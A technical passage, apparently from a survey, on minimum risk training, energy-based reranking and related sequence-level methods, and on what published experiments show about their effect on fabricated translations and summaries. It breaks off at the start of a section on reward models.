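Minimum risk training keeps the softmax and changes only the loss. Researchers had long used it in older statistical translation systems, and Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought it to neural ones. The risk is the expected loss of the model's own translations. An exact calculation would need a sum over every possible translation, so the method samples a set of candidates $S(x)$ for each source sentence $x$ and computes

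$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_{\tilde y \in S(x)} Q(\tilde y \mid x)\, \Delta(\tilde y, y^*) \qquad\qquad Q(\tilde y \mid x) = \frac{p(\tilde y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S(x)} p(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

Here $y^*$ is the reference translation, and $\Delta$ measures how far a candidate is from it, for example as the negative of its sentence-level BLEU. Suppose three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.5 and −0.3. If the model gives them weights $Q$ of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the worst candidate gets the most weight and the risk is −0.50. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the risk falls to −0.83.

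The parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly $Q$ favours probable candidates. Whole translations can differ greatly in probability. If two candidates have log-probabilities of −20 and −30, then with $\alpha = 1$ the first gets more than 99.99% of the weight, and the second hardly affects training. With $\alpha = 0.005$, the value that Shen and colleagues chose, the weights are 51% and 49%. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.1 lowered BLEU sharply.

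Differentiating the risk shows how close the method is to REINFORCE:

$$\nabla \mathcal{R} = \alpha \sum_{\tilde y \in S(x)} Q(\tilde y \mid x)\, \big(\Delta(\tilde y, y^*) - \bar\Delta\big)\, \nabla \log p(\tilde y \mid x)$$

The baseline is $\bar\Delta$, the average loss of the candidates under $Q$. Minimising the risk makes candidates with a below-average loss more probable and the others less probable. The loss $\Delta$ need not be differentiable, so it can be any score for a finished translation.

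With up to 100 sampled candidates per sentence, minimum risk training raised BLEU on Chinese–English validation data from 30.70 to 37.34. The gains for English–French and English–German were only about 1.5 points. In one example, the likelihood-trained system translated a reference to two US Senate assistants as "a chinese foreign office assistant policy assistant", while minimum risk training produced "two senate foreign policy assistants". The gain in BLEU depended on the loss used in training. When Shen and colleagues trained with an edit-distance measure instead of BLEU, the edit distance improved, but BLEU was slightly lower than the likelihood-trained system's.

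### A direct test on fabricated translations

BLEU does not distinguish a clumsy translation from an invented one. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, therefore had people check translations for invented content. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but its content was unrelated to the source. This is a narrow definition of fabrication, since it compares the translation only with the source sentence.

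They trained German–English systems on medical text and tested them in four other domains (information technology, law, the Koran and subtitles). They trained each system on likelihood first and then with minimum risk training, using four sampled candidates, $\alpha = 0.005$ and a loss of one minus sentence-level BLEU. They ran the experiment with and without label smoothing, which reserves some of the target probability for tokens other than the correct one. In the main comparison, two native German speakers rated the fluency and adequacy of 500 out-of-domain translations per system. The raters agreed only moderately, with kappa values of 0.44 for fluency and 0.54 for adequacy, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

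| Training | BLEU, medical text | BLEU, other domains | Fabricated, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 58.3 | 9.7 | 35% |
| Likelihood, then minimum risk | 58.4 | 10.2 | 29% |
| Likelihood with label smoothing | 58.9 | 11.2 | 33% |
| The same, then minimum risk | 58.8 | 12.0 | 26% |

Both reductions were statistically significant at the 5% level. On medical text, the likelihood-trained systems fabricated only 1% or 2% of translations, and minimum risk training hardly changed BLEU. BLEU was a poor guide to fabrication in the other domains. Label smoothing alone raised BLEU by 1.5 points and reduced fabrication by two percentage points, while minimum risk training without label smoothing raised BLEU by only 0.5 points and reduced fabrication by six percentage points.

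Many of the fabrications were stock phrases from medical leaflets. "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") became "Do not pass it" after likelihood training and "We have found it" after minimum risk training. A line from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines" after likelihood training and "Do not apply to dleugner" after minimum risk training. "Dleugner" is a garbled form of *Ableugner*, German for "denier". The raters marked this second translation as both disfluent and inadequate, so it did not count as a fabrication. Some of the reduction in fabrications therefore came from translations that were still wrong but whose errors were easier to notice.

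To find out why decoding did not eliminate fabrications, Wang and Sennrich paired each out-of-domain source with both its correct reference and a random sentence of the same length from the medical test set. For each system, they averaged the token probabilities at each position. The likelihood-trained system assigned clearly higher probabilities to the references only for the first few tokens. After that, the probabilities for the random sentences were about as high. If a decoder began with the wrong words, continuing with them would therefore be about as probable as continuing a correct translation.

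After minimum risk training, the reference translations also kept an advantage over fabricated ones at later positions. A small advantage at each token compounds. If each correct token had a probability of 0.5 and each fabricated one 0.4, the correct translation would be about 87 times as probable as the fabricated one after 20 tokens.

The weakness resembles label bias, since later evidence does too little to lower the score of a bad start. But the encoder had already read the whole source sentence, so the theorem about models with partial input does not apply. Minimum risk training also reduced the problem while keeping the locally normalised softmax, so the fault lay at least partly in what the model had learned.

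The analysis also suggests that a wider beam should make fabrication worse. A wider beam keeps more bad beginnings alive past the first few tokens, and some of them then overtake the correct translation. The measured rates rose with the beam size:

| Training | Beam of 1 | Beam of 4 | Beam of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| Likelihood, then minimum risk | 24% | 29% | 33% |
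| Likelihood with label smoothing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| The same, then minimum risk | 24% | 26% | 32% |

Minimum risk training had the lower rate in every comparison, but the figures for beams of 1 and 50 come from only 200 translations per system. If the samples are independent, the standard error of each difference is between four and five percentage points, so most of those differences are not convincing on their own.

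### Practice with mistakes or a better signal

Wang and Sennrich attribute part of the fabrication to exposure bias, because minimum risk training lets the decoder train on its own outputs. But this training also introduces a score for how similar each complete output is to a reference translation. "Do not drive or use machines" shares almost no word sequences with the correct translation of the line from the Koran, so it gets a low BLEU score and training makes it less likely. This scoring would discourage fabrication even if exposure bias did no harm. A control system trained on its own outputs without the similarity score could have separated the two explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

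*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) provides some evidence for the exposure explanation. It traces each prediction back through the network and divides the credit between the source sentence and the translation so far, with shares that add up to one. When English–French systems had to continue a fluent but unrelated sentence, the source's share dropped sharply, even if the unrelated text was only one token long. The share stayed highest in the system with minimum risk training. Target-side word dropout also raised the source's share. It replaces 10% of the preceding target words with random ones during training, which trains the decoder on wrong context without a sequence-level reward. Replacing words in the source sentence instead did not have this effect.

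Practice with imperfect context can therefore make a decoder rely more on the source. Minimum risk training had a larger effect with unrelated text and was the only method that made the decoder concentrate on fewer source words, so the reward may also have contributed. The experiments measured reliance on the source but did not count fabrications, so they do not show how much word dropout would have reduced them. Training on more data also increased reliance on the source, without a change of objective.

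### How much exposure bias matters

Several researchers doubted that exposure bias was a serious problem. Translations tend to get worse towards the end of a sentence, and this was often cited as evidence for it. In *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) trained systems to write translations backwards, from the last word to the first. If accumulated errors were the main cause, the beginning of the sentence should now be worse. For translations into English, German and Chinese, the left half was still better. For Japanese, the right half was better in both directions. Wu, Tan and colleagues attributed the difference to grammar, because English tends to put the main elements first and modifiers later, and Japanese does the reverse.

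They also supplied the correct preceding words at test time, which removes exposure bias. In left-to-right German–English translation, this raised BLEU by 0.54 for the first half of the sentence and 0.86 for the second. The larger gain in the second half shows that errors accumulate, but the effect was modest.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, ran a similar test on a language model trained on Wikipedia articles. The model continued either real text or its own earlier output, and people rated the results from 0 to 5. Continuations of 60 tokens of real text scored 3.61 for quality and 3.93 for consistency with the context, while continuations of 60 tokens of the model's own text scored 3.59 and 3.80. The gap did not grow with the length of the preceding text. When the researchers shuffled the preceding words, the model's output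 recovered as it wrote.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion. They analysed generation as imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying an expert's actions, and found that errors accumulated and lowered the quality of the text. They added that perplexity, the usual measure of next-token prediction, does not capture this accumulation. Perplexity scores each token after correct text, so it does not measure mistakes that follow from earlier mistakes.

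These results are partly compatible because the tasks differ. A model that continues an encyclopaedia article has no source sentence to reproduce, and raters can give fluent fabrications full marks for quality. In translation, fluent output can hide a complete loss of the source's meaning. Wang and Sennrich conclude that the size of the problem varies greatly with the data, which fits their finding that about a third of translations were fabricated in unfamiliar domains, compared with 1% or 2% in the familiar one.

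### When the most probable translation is empty

Beam search can fail in two ways. A search error occurs when the search misses the model's most probable output. A model error occurs when the model gives a bad output a higher probability than a good one. Until 2019, researchers could not count search errors exactly because they had no practical way to find the most probable output.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search exactly for a model's most probable translation. An output only becomes less probable as it grows, so the search can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than a complete one found by beam search. This eliminates enough possibilities to make the search feasible for research, though not for everyday use. They applied it to 2,169 English sentences with German references.

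| Search method | BLEU | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was an empty one. This was still true for 25.8% of them with a larger and better network. Beam search produced good translations partly because it failed to find the most probable output. Ending the sentence immediately is rarely among the ten most probable first steps, so beam search drops the empty translation before the probabilities of longer candidates fall below its own.

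This length bias arises because a translation's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with each added token. Suppose a model gives the end marker a probability of only 0.001 at the first step, and gives every token of a good 20-token translation a probability of 0.7. The good translation has a probability of $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.0008, which is lower than that of the empty one. The problem is worse for longer sentences, and in the experiment, exact search returned an empty translation for almost every source sentence longer than 40 tokens. Widening the beam in beam search causes a milder form of the problem. According to the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), BLEU on an English–German test peaked with a beam of ten, after which translations became too short.

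When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty translations by requiring outputs to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were still only slightly longer than the minimum. Dividing the log-probability by length, as is usual, corrected the lengths, but exact search then scored 36.4 BLEU on a subset of the sentences, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search.

There are competing explanations. Stahlberg and Byrne cite Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), who blame the locally normalised likelihood objective and argue that, with limited data and regularisation, it underestimates how much better the correct translation is than shorter ones. Murray and Chiang (2018) likewise argue that a locally normalised model does not easily estimate how much probability the remaining words will need.

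Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that even a perfectly trained model can give a bad output the highest probability. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. Each good translation has a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/20$ and each bad output $\varepsilon/10$, so a good one remains the most probable as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 1/3. A scientific paper, however, might have $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and a bad output is then the most probable if $\varepsilon$ exceeds about $8 \times 10^{-30}$. Exact search would therefore always return a bad output, even when $\varepsilon$ is so small that sampling would almost never produce one. The same argument applies to globally normalised models, because one that fitted the same data perfectly would have the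 same distribution.

They also repeated the exact search on larger language models, using 1,000 instructions. The most probable reply was empty for 70.7% of the instructions with LLaMA-7B, which had no instruction training. This fell to 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. LLaMA's non-empty replies were mostly to factual questions with a single answer, where the probability is not divided among many good replies. An empty reply asserts nothing, so it is not a fabrication, but these results show that the most probable complete output can be useless even when a model's ordinary samples are good.

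### Inexact search as a source of label bias

*An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization*, by Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, identifies another way local normalisation could matter, even if the encoder reads the whole source sentence. Suppose a beam of two holds a wrong partial translation and a correct one, each with a probability of 0.5. The model gives one continuation of the wrong translation a probability of 0.9, and the two best continuations of the correct one 0.6 and 0.4. The products are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20, so the beam keeps the wrong translation and drops the second continuation of the correct one.

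A globally normalised model can learn to give low scores to every continuation of the wrong translation, which removes it from the beam. In a locally normalised model, the probabilities of those continuations must sum to one. The model can still remove them from the beam by spreading the probability thinly over thousands of words, but this may be harder to learn. Exact search would eliminate the problem, since the two kinds of model are equally expressive here.

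To test this, Goyal and colleagues trained local and global models through a smooth approximation of beam search. Ordinary beam search makes a hard choice of candidates, which blocks the gradient. Their version replaces that choice with weighted averages, so the gradient of the loss on the final output can reach every earlier step. They started training from either an ordinary likelihood-trained model or a self-normalised one, in which an extra penalty had kept the softmax denominator close to one, so that its raw scores already worked almost like probabilities. The table gives BLEU for German–English translation.

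| Starting model | Before, with beam search | After local training | After global training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.62 | 29.28 | 26.24 |
| Self-normalised | 26.63 | 27.71 | 29.27 |

With the self-normalised initialisation, global training scored 1.56 points higher than local training. But the best local model, which used the ordinary initialisation, did as well as the best global one. The comparison shows that normalisation can affect training, but not that global models end up better.

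Most of the 1.56-point advantage also comes from length. The global model's translations were 95.9% as long as the references, and the local model's were 91.8%. BLEU penalises short output, and without that penalty the reported word overlaps would give scores of about 30.5 for the global model and 30.3 for the local one. Global training therefore seems to have reduced length bias more than it improved word choice, and the experiment did not count fabrications.

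In a second task, labelling words with one of 1,284 grammatical categories, the researchers controlled how much of the input the model had. From the self-normalised start, the global model reached 85.50% accuracy and the local one 83.35% when they had only the words up to the current position. With the whole sentence, the local model was marginally ahead, at 92.78% to 92.63%. From the ordinary start, the two were almost equal in both conditions. Access to the whole sentence improved accuracy far more than global normalisation did.

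### A later test with a large language model

Large language models have since become competitive with dedicated translation systems, and they seldom fabricate on ordinary text. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (Tang, Chatterjee and Garg, 2025) started from ALMA-7B-R, a translator built on Llama 2. When ALMA-7B-R translated English news sentences, an automatic detector found fabrications in 0.01% to 0.46% of the translations, depending on the target language.

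They collected these failures from millions of translated sentences and paired each one with a better translation of the same sentence. To find the better version, they sampled 40 alternatives from the model and kept the one closest in meaning to the source. Training then compared the good translation $y^+$ with the fabricated one $y^-$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^- \mid x)}\right) - \log p(y^+ \mid x)$$

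The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the comparison. The first term rewards a larger gap between the two complete translations, and the second is the ordinary likelihood of the good translation. The version they used also gave more weight to pairs that differed more in quality. Fabrication fell by 96% on average across five target languages, and by 89% across three languages not included in this training. The comparison term was crucial to this reduction, which imitating good translations alone did not achieve.

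This is a far larger relative reduction than the roughly one fifth that Wang and Sennrich achieved, but the experiments differ in more than model size. Tang and colleagues tested on the same kind of news text that supplied their training pairs, and they trained the model specifically to avoid fabrication rather than to increase general similarity to a reference. They also used the same detector to choose the training pairs and count the remaining failures. Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of the Chinese and 87% of the German translations it had flagged before training, but the trained model could still have learned to produce fabrications the detector misses.

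## Reranking and training with energy-based models, 2019 to 2026

Another approach leaves the language model unchanged, unlike minimum risk training and preference training. The model generates several complete candidates, and a second network scores each one. The second network can read a candidate in both directions, and its scores don't have to sum to one at any step. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, turned this idea into a full probability model of text. They hoped to avoid exposure bias and label bias and to make longer passages more coherent.

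### A language model multiplied by an energy

They keep an ordinary language model $p_{\text{LM}}$ fixed and multiply its probability for each complete text by a correction:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(-E(x,y))}{Z(x)} \qquad\qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} p_{\text{LM}}(y' \mid x)\, \exp(-E(x,y'))$$

$x$ is the opening of a text and $y$ is its continuation. Before the division by $Z$, an energy of 0 leaves the probability unchanged, and an energy of 2 multiplies it by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. Deng and colleagues call the model "residual" because the energy only has to correct the errors the language model leaves. The optimum of reward training given earlier has the same form, with the negative reward as the energy.

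Maximum-likelihood training would need samples from the combined model, which are too expensive to draw. Noise-contrastive estimation replaces it with a classification task. The energy network gets continuations that people wrote, $y^+$, and continuations that the language model generated from the same openings, $y^-$. It learns to tell them apart by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y^+}\!\left[\log \frac{1}{1+\exp E(x,y^+)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y^-}\!\left[\log \frac{1}{1+\exp(-E(x,y^-))}\right]$$

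The fraction $1/(1+e^{E})$ is the network's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the text. An energy of −2 means 88%, and an energy of 2 means 12%. With equal numbers of both kinds of text, the best possible classifier outputs $p_{\text{human}}/(p_{\text{human}}+p_{\text{LM}})$, so the ideal energy is

$$E^*(x,y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{human}}(y \mid x)}$$

With this energy, the model matches the distribution of human text exactly, and $Z = 1$. This requires unlimited data, a flexible enough network, and a language model that gives some probability to everything people write.

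The system generates text by importance resampling. It draws $n$ candidates from the language model, weights each by $\exp(-E)$, and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. The weights leave out the language model's probability because it already determines how often each candidate is drawn. As $n$ grows, the output's distribution approaches that of the combined model.

### Perplexity with an unknown partition function

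Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better. Calculating it for the combined model requires $\log Z$. Since $Z$ is the average of $\exp(-E)$ over the language model's outputs, a sample of $n$ continuations gives the estimate

$$T_n = \log \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(-E(x,y_i))$$

On average $T_n$ is too low, by an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/n$. Deng and colleagues pair it with a second estimate, $T_n + 2(n-1)(T_n - T_{n-1})$, which is too high by about the same amount. Together they give a range for the perplexity. The range is reliable only when $n$ is large, and the main results use 100,000 samples. At the last token of a passage, where the exact value can be calculated, the estimates were close to it.

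The table gives perplexity on news articles. Each test passage had an opening of 120 tokens and a continuation of 40.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base language model | 203 | 17.57 |
| Larger ordinary language model | 408 | 15.74 |
| Base model with an energy that reads left to right | 203 + 203 | 15.57–15.58 |
| Base model with an energy that reads in both directions | 203 + 125 | 14.61–14.64 |
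| The same with a larger energy network, pretrained on additional text | 203 + 355 | 13.97–14.00 |

The left-to-right energy model was only slightly better than an ordinary model enlarged to the same size. Most of the improvement came from reading the text in both directions, which is possible when scoring a whole text but not when predicting the next token.

For the human evaluation, the system drew 10,000 candidates for each of 333 openings, and people chose the better of two continuations. They preferred the two bidirectional versions to the base model for 56% and 59% of the openings. The left-to-right version won 53%, which was not statistically significant. Human text won 55% of comparisons with a stronger bidirectional version. The evaluators did not judge whether the claims in the continuations were true.

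### What the negative examples teach

Suppose the language model's probabilities for the birthday question are 0.6 for a fabricated date, 0.1 for the true date and 0.3 for "not sure". The table shows how three energies affect these probabilities.

| Energy | Fabricated date | True date | "Not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 for the fabrication, 0 for the others | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
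| Fluency only | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Human or machine, with no information about the date | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

In the second row, the fabrication's weight falls to 0.6 × $e^{-2}$, or 0.081. The three weights now sum to 0.481, and dividing by this sum gives the new probabilities. In the third row, all three answers are equally fluent and get the same energy, so dividing by $Z$ cancels it.

The last row uses the ideal energy for telling human text from machine text. Biographies almost always give a date, so suppose people write a date 99% of the time at this point and "not sure" 1% of the time. The language model gives a date only 70% of the time. A classifier that cannot tell the right date from the wrong one has to give both the same energy, and the best value is log(0.7/0.99), or −0.35. For "not sure" it is log(0.3/0.01), or 3.4. The combined model gives dates as often as people do,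 but the fabrication rate rises from 60% to 85%. A classifier that had learned the true date would have lowered the rate.

*Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues, 2020) labels text 1 if a person wrote it and 0 if a model generated it, regardless of whether it is true. This is a problem for reducing fabrication, because a misprinted date in a newspaper counts as a positive example and a true sentence from the language model counts as a negative one. One of the paper's three training collections consists of novels, in which most of the events are invented.

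The classifier can also succeed by recognising typical faults of machine text, which Deng and colleagues consider easier to model than human writing. They conclude that resampling mostly reduces the weight of the base model's worst samples. To detect fabrication, an energy function needs training data with fabrications among the negative examples and well-supported answers among the positive ones. Tang and colleagues' preference pairs, described above, had this structure.

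### Reranking translations

A translation experiment shows how much it matters which sample is chosen from a model's output, even when truth is not the goal. In *Energy-Based Reranking*, Bhattacharyya, Rooshenas and colleagues (2020) drew 100 translations of each German sentence from an ordinary model. Using the reference translation to pick the best of them gave a BLEU score of 67.54, compared with 33.87 for beam search. The samples included good translations, but the model's probabilities were a poor guide to which ones were good.

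They trained an energy network to rank candidates as BLEU would, without access to the reference at test time. For a better candidate $y_h$ and a worse one $y_l$, the loss is

$$L = \max\!\big(0,\; \alpha\,[\text{BLEU}(y_h) - \text{BLEU}(y_l)] + E(y_h) - E(y_l)\big)$$

The loss is zero once the better candidate's energy is lower by a margin proportional to the difference in BLEU.

| Selection method | BLEU, German–English |
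|---|---|
| Beam search | 33.87 |
| Human-versus-machine energy, reads the translation only | 34.47 |
| BLEU-ranked energy, reads the translation only | 35.68 |
| BLEU-ranked energy, reads source and translation | 37.58 |
| Best of 100 candidates, chosen with the reference | 67.54 |

Noise-contrastive training gained 0.6 points over beam search, and ranking the model's own samples gained three times as much with the same inputs. When the researchers always used the human reference as the better member of each pair, the ranking method scored 33.75, just below beam search. They explain that the model rarely produces the exact reference, so learning to recognise it helps little in choosing between two imperfect translations.

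Computing the energy from the source sentence as well as the translation added another 1.9 BLEU points. An energy computed from the translation alone can still identify fluent text. In one test, it was lower for the original sentence than for a version with a few neighbouring words shuffled 87% of the time. But "Do not drive or use machines", a fabrication from Wang and Sennrich's experiment, is fluent English, and only a comparison with the source, a line from the Koran, can show that it is not a translation. Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not measure fabrication, and BLEU tracks it poorly.

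### Reranking summaries for factual consistency

Summarisation is a more direct test, because a summary should contain only information from its source. Pernes, Mendes and Martins (2022), in *Improving abstractive summarization with energy-based re-ranking*, trained an energy network to choose among eight summaries from BART, a standard summarisation model. The training target combined two automatic scores. One measures consistency by averaging the confidence that each token of the summary has support in the source. The other measures relevance, partly by comparing the summary with a human-written one.

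The network learns from the complete ranking of the candidates. If $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_k$ run from the best score to the worst, the loss is

$$L = -\log \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\exp(-E(x,\hat y_i))}{\sum_{j=i}^{k} \exp(-E(x,\hat y_j))}$$

Each factor is the probability of choosing the best remaining candidate. The partition function contains at most eight terms, so calculating it takes almost no compute.

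The reranker was tested on two collections of news articles, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. XSum's one-sentence summaries stray further from the wording of the source and contain more fabrications. On FactCC, a separate automatic measure of consistency, the reranker raised the score from 55.68 to 61.67 on CNN/DailyMail, but only from 26.28 to 27.12 on XSum.

Two linguists then compared summaries of 30 articles from each collection. On CNN/DailyMail, they judged the reranked summary more consistent than BART's in 13% of cases, less consistent in 7%, and equally consistent in 80%. On XSum, the figures were 15%, 13% and 72%. With 60 judgments per collection, the reranked summary was more consistent in about eight and less consistent in four on CNN/DailyMail, compared with nine and eight on XSum. These counts are too small to show a reliable reduction in fabrication.

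The training target was also unreliable. One XSum article reported that Portugal would offer citizenship to descendants of Jews forced out of the country. BART's usual summary correctly referred to Jews "who fled the country". The reranker replaced it with one about Jews "who fled to Portugal", and the consistency score rose from 86.8% to 93.1%. A score that averages over tokens can easily miss this kind of error because nearly all the words fit the article.

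The linguists also compared the reranker with CLIFF, a summariser trained with deliberately inconsistent summaries as negative examples. On XSum they found CLIFF's summary more consistent in 27% of cases and the reranker's in 10%. The reranker's summary had the higher automatic score on 22 of the 30 articles. Pernes and colleagues recommend caution with reranking when summaries depart far from the source's wording.

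### Candidates and their cost

These methods require extra computation every time they produce an output. Deng and colleagues generated 10,000 candidates of 40 tokens in their human evaluation, or 400,000 tokens for each passage they kept. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' best-known configuration, which reads source and translation together, took 836 milliseconds per German sentence with 100 candidates, compared with 572 for beam search. Pernes and colleagues used eight candidates and found that more candidates improved the score the reranker was trained on.

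A reranker cannot return an answer that the language model never produced. If the model gives a fabricated date with probability 0.6, eight independent samples are all fabrications less than 2% of the time. If the probability is 0.99, all the samples are fabrications 92% of the time with eight samples and 37% of the time with 100. Deng and colleagues warn that the search becomes "catastrophically inefficient" with a poor base model. In Sinhala–English translation, even the best of 100 candidates, chosen by comparison with the reference translation, scored only 14.71 BLEU. Reranking raised the score from 7.10 to 10.47.

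One error in the summarisation test occurred because the energy network could choose only among BART's eight candidates. An article described a soldier in a coma after an avalanche, and the reranked summary reported his death. CLIFF had produced a correct summary, and the network gave it a lower energy than the false one (1.66 against 1.82), but CLIFF's summary was not among the candidates.

Resampling also hides when all the candidates are bad. If eight fabrications each have an energy of 5, each has a 1-in-8 chance of selection, just as if their energies were 0. The cheque reader's softmax discarded the same kind of information when it turned a stray stroke into a confident "1". A system can avoid this by abstaining when the lowest energy is above a fixed limit. Pernes and colleagues' results give some support for this, since their network generally assigned higher energies to summaries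 from XSum, the collection with more fabrications.

### Energy-Based Fine-Tuning

Extra sampling can be done during training instead of each time the model is used. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) introduced Energy-Based Fine-Tuning, which trains an ordinary language model to produce completions that resemble real ones as a whole. A frozen copy of the model turns each prompt and completion into a long list of features, $\phi$, which are numbers taken from its intermediate layers. The loss is the squared distance between the average features of the model's completions and those of real completions.

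The model samples $n$ completions of a text, $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_n$, and each one gets a reward based on the real completion $y$:

$$r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat y_j)^{\top}\phi(y) \;-\; \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{j' \ne j} \phi(\hat y_j)^{\top}\phi(\hat y_{j'})$$

The first term rewards similarity to the real completion. The second penalises similarity to the other samples, which discourages the model from producing the same completion every time. A REINFORCE update then adjusts the model.

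The method never uses a separate energy network. Its name comes from a theoretical result that, with a KL penalty, the best solution would be the original model multiplied by the exponential of a weighted sum of features, which is a residual energy-based model. The experiments leave out that penalty, and the trained model still applies a softmax at every step.

The table compares the method with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the ordinary token-level loss, and with reinforcement learning, where the reward is passing unit tests for code and the BLEU score for translation. The models had 1.5 billion parameters for code and about one billion for translation. COMET is a learned measure of translation quality. Both task scores use greedy decoding.

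| Training | Coding problems solved | Token-level loss on held-out code | Translation, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 0.338 | 0.644 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 0.289 | 0.717 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.5% | 0.774 | 0.697 |
| Energy-Based Fine-Tuning | 54.8% | 0.207 | 0.725 |

Energy-Based Fine-Tuning achieved a lower token-level loss than training on that loss directly. It also solved slightly more coding problems than reinforcement learning, without running any tests on the code during training. In translation, reinforcement learning scored higher when it started from a model already trained with supervision, reaching 0.724, but Energy-Based Fine-Tuning reached 0.734 from the same start. Updates with Energy-Based Fine-Tuning are slower than supervised ones. The experiments used models of up to seven billion parameters and training completions of only eight tokens.

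None of these measures counts fabrications. Jelassi and colleagues call the model "calibrated" when its average features match those of real text, which does not mean that its confidence matches its accuracy. The method still trains a model to resemble its training text. With rich enough features, the new loss and the token-level loss have the same minimum, which is the distribution of that text. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, an introduction to the method, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that perfect token-level training would also remove compounding errors, and the advantage they claim is for imperfect models.

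### Language models with an internal energy

Other researchers have built the energy into the language model itself. In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) trained a network to assign an energy to a context and a proposed prediction together. For text, the prediction is a distribution over the next token. It starts out random, and the program repeatedly adjusts it to lower the energy. They report that, compared with an ordinary transformer, performance improved up to 35% faster as they scaled up training, and extra computation at generation time helped 29% more on language tasks.

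The model learns the energy from unlabelled text. The energy, though described as a verifier, measures how well a prediction fits its context, not whether a statement is correct. A later test suggests it can also be a weak guide for choosing between candidates. *Energy-guided Recursive Model* (2026) tested a small energy-based transformer, with 45 million parameters, by selecting the lowest-energy candidate from eight sets of predictions. This reduced perplexity by only 0.02%, compared with 1.74% for the paper's own method, which uses a memory of earlier continuations.

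The "Energy-Based Foundation Models" of Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use an energy to adjust an internal state before each token, then apply an ordinary softmax. They are trained with the ordinary token-level loss, so despite their name they are locally normalised and never score a complete reply. In one comparison, the largest version, with about one billion parameters, averaged 44.7% on 19 question-answering tasks, compared with 39.8% for a conventional model of the same depth. On questions about facts from Wikidata, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 54.3%. The evaluation did not measure fabrication or abstention. Training needs second-order gradients, which current software cannot easily split across several processors, so the model's size is limited to what fits on one.

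Two other methods do address fabrication, using energies computed from existing models. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) group sampled answers by meaning and calculate an energy from their logits, before the softmax removes the logits' overall level. They report that this detects fabricated answers better than semantic entropy, which is based on the normalised probabilities. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) deals with models that sometimes mention objects missing from the images they describe. It calculates an energy at each layer and generates the answer from the layer with the lowest energy.

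Adding two energies favours outputs that satisfy the requirements of both, as Dai and Du (2026) explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*. A system could add an energy for fluency to one for support in a source document, without retraining the language model. This works only if each energy is accurate and neither is so large that the other has little effect. Dai and Du also treat verifiers as energies, so a judgment of correctness can replace the human-or-machine label.

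## Reward models and verifiers, 2019 to 2024

BLEU and the other similarity scores need a reference text, and most requests to a chatbot have none. People can still say which of two replies they prefer, and a program can sometimes check an answer. From 2019 onwards, developers turned both into sequence-level scores and trained chat models on them. The original experiments used GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. Researchers have since tested some of the findings on newer models.

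### Fitting a score to comparisons

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, describe the standard construction: developers replace the layer that outputs logits with one that outputs a single number, $R(x,y)$, for a prompt and a complete reply. The training data are pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a label for the one a person preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$:

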